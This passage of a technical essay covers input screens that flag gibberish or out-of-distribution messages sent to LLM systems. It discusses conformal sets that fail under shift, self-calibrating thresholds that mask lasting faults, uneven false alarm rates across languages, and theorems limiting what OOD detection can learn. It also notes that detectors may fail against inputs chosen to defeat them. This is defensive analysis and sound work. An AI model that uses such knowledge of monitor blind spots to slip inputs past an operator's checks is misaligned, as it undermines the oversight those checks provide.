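A large change in the input may be easy to notice. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) used conformal methods to produce sets of plausible labels for network traffic. Each set was supposed to contain the right label 90% of the time. On traffic from a different dataset, two models still ranked the right label first in 77% to 78% of cases, but their sets never contained it. Across all the tests, at least 96% of the sets were empty, which should happen at most 10% of the time. A sudden rise in the share of messages flagged by an input screen would be a similar warning, though someone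 would still have to read a sample to find out whether normal traffic had changed or gibberish had become more common.

A threshold can also adjust itself, rising after each flag and falling slightly after each accepted message. This keeps the long-run flag rate near its target, but Atarmla (2026) proves in *The Price of Self-Calibration* that it also hides lasting problems. If each flag raises the threshold by 0.099 and each accepted message lowers it by 0.001, the target rate is 1%. If a fault then permanently raises every score by 5 points, the system produces about 50 extra flags before the rate returns to 1%, although the fault is still there. If scores instead rise by 0.0001 per message, the flag rate rises only to 1.1%, even after 100,000 messages have raised the scores by 10 points.

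### Unequal false alarms

A guaranteed limit on the false alarm rate across all traffic may not hold for each group of users. If 90% of messages are in English with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and the rest are in other languages with a rate of 9.1%, the overall rate is 1%. Separate thresholds for each language or format would fix this, but each would need its own calibration messages.

Protect AI designed its gibberish scanner only for English, and according to its documentation, the scanner sometimes flags valid text as "mild gibberish". Zychlinski and Kainan report that characters per token became much less reliable on Chinese and Arabic. Many Chinese words have one or two characters, so normal Chinese can fall below a threshold of 2.7 characters per token. They propose using GPT-2's tokenizer to identify such scripts first, because it often splits a single Chinese character into several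 tokens. They did not test encoded text in those languages.

Despite its high accuracy on English, the check could still raise many false alarms. Encoded prompts made up five sixths of the test data. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the overall accuracy of 99.8% implies about 243 errors. If all of them were false alarms, the check would have wrongly flagged 1.2% of normal prompts.

Commercial filters can stop gibberish. One blocked most of the random strings sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, but we can't tell how selective it is without knowing what share of unusual but valid messages it blocks.

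### What no detector can learn

An operator can collect normal messages but cannot collect every kind of strange input in advance. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, without assumptions about the unknown inputs, no method that learns only from normal data is guaranteed to approach the best possible detection performance as the data grow.

No detector can always be right when the same text is sometimes normal and sometimes not. Some errors are unavoidable even without this overlap. Suppose an operator's sample contains no Base64. A few users may send valid Base64 messages that the sample missed, or all Base64 may come from a faulty program. The sample is the same in both cases, so the detector makes the same decision about Base64 in both and is wrong in one.

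Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection can be unlearnable even when normal and unknown inputs don't overlap and the detector can use as much normal data as each case requires. Detection becomes learnable if every unknown input lies more than a known distance from all normal ones. A detector can then accept anything within that distance of a collected example and reject everything else. It never accepts an unknown input, and it wrongly rejects fewer normal ones as the collection grows. But this can take an enormous number of examples in spaces with many dimensions, and fluent nonsense may differ from a sensible question by only a word or two.

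For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable when normal and abnormal inputs do not overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text of limited length meets this condition, but this helps little in practice because most normal messages are new, so a detector cannot memorise them all and reject everything else. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and colleagues, 2024) extended the impossibility results to AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, so the results do not depend on a poor choice of threshold.

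These theorems do not rule out a good detector for a specified kind of input, such as random tokens. But a detector's results on accidental gibberish may not hold for inputs that people choose to defeat it.

### An outside detector or a model that abstains

A model trained to say when a message makes no sense doesn't need a separate screen, and it can ask the user about the exact word it did not understand. Some recent chatbots object to most fluent nonsense, which a perplexity filter would accept. But this trained behavior has no threshold for an operator to adjust, and it may change with the next version of the model. With a separate detector, the operator can measure the false alarm rate and block a tool call regardless of what the model writes.

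Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested a combination of prompting and probing on questions from Reddit, some of which rested on false assumptions. Wagner instructed Llama-3.1-8B to point out any false assumption instead of answering, either for every question or only when a probe on the model's hidden states flagged the question as suspicious.

| Method | False assumptions challenged | Sound questions wrongly challenged |
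|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Instruction for every question | 74% | 57% |
| Instruction when the probe flags the question | 42% | 14% |

About a quarter of the questions in the original collection contain a false assumption. At that rate, 30% of the model's challenges would be justified with the instruction alone, and 50% with the probe. The probe made the model more selective, but it also missed more false assumptions. The challenges were not always correct. When the model received the instruction for every question, an automatic check confirmed a correct challenge for only 47% of the questions with false assumptions.

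The experiment used an instruction rather than training, so it does not show whether a model trained to abstain would still benefit from a probe. Training can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of gibberish, as it did for the text classifiers that learned an "invalid" label. For a model with tools, the two approaches can be combined so that the model asks for clarification when it recognises nonsense, and an outside check blocks irreversible actions in some of the cases the model misses.
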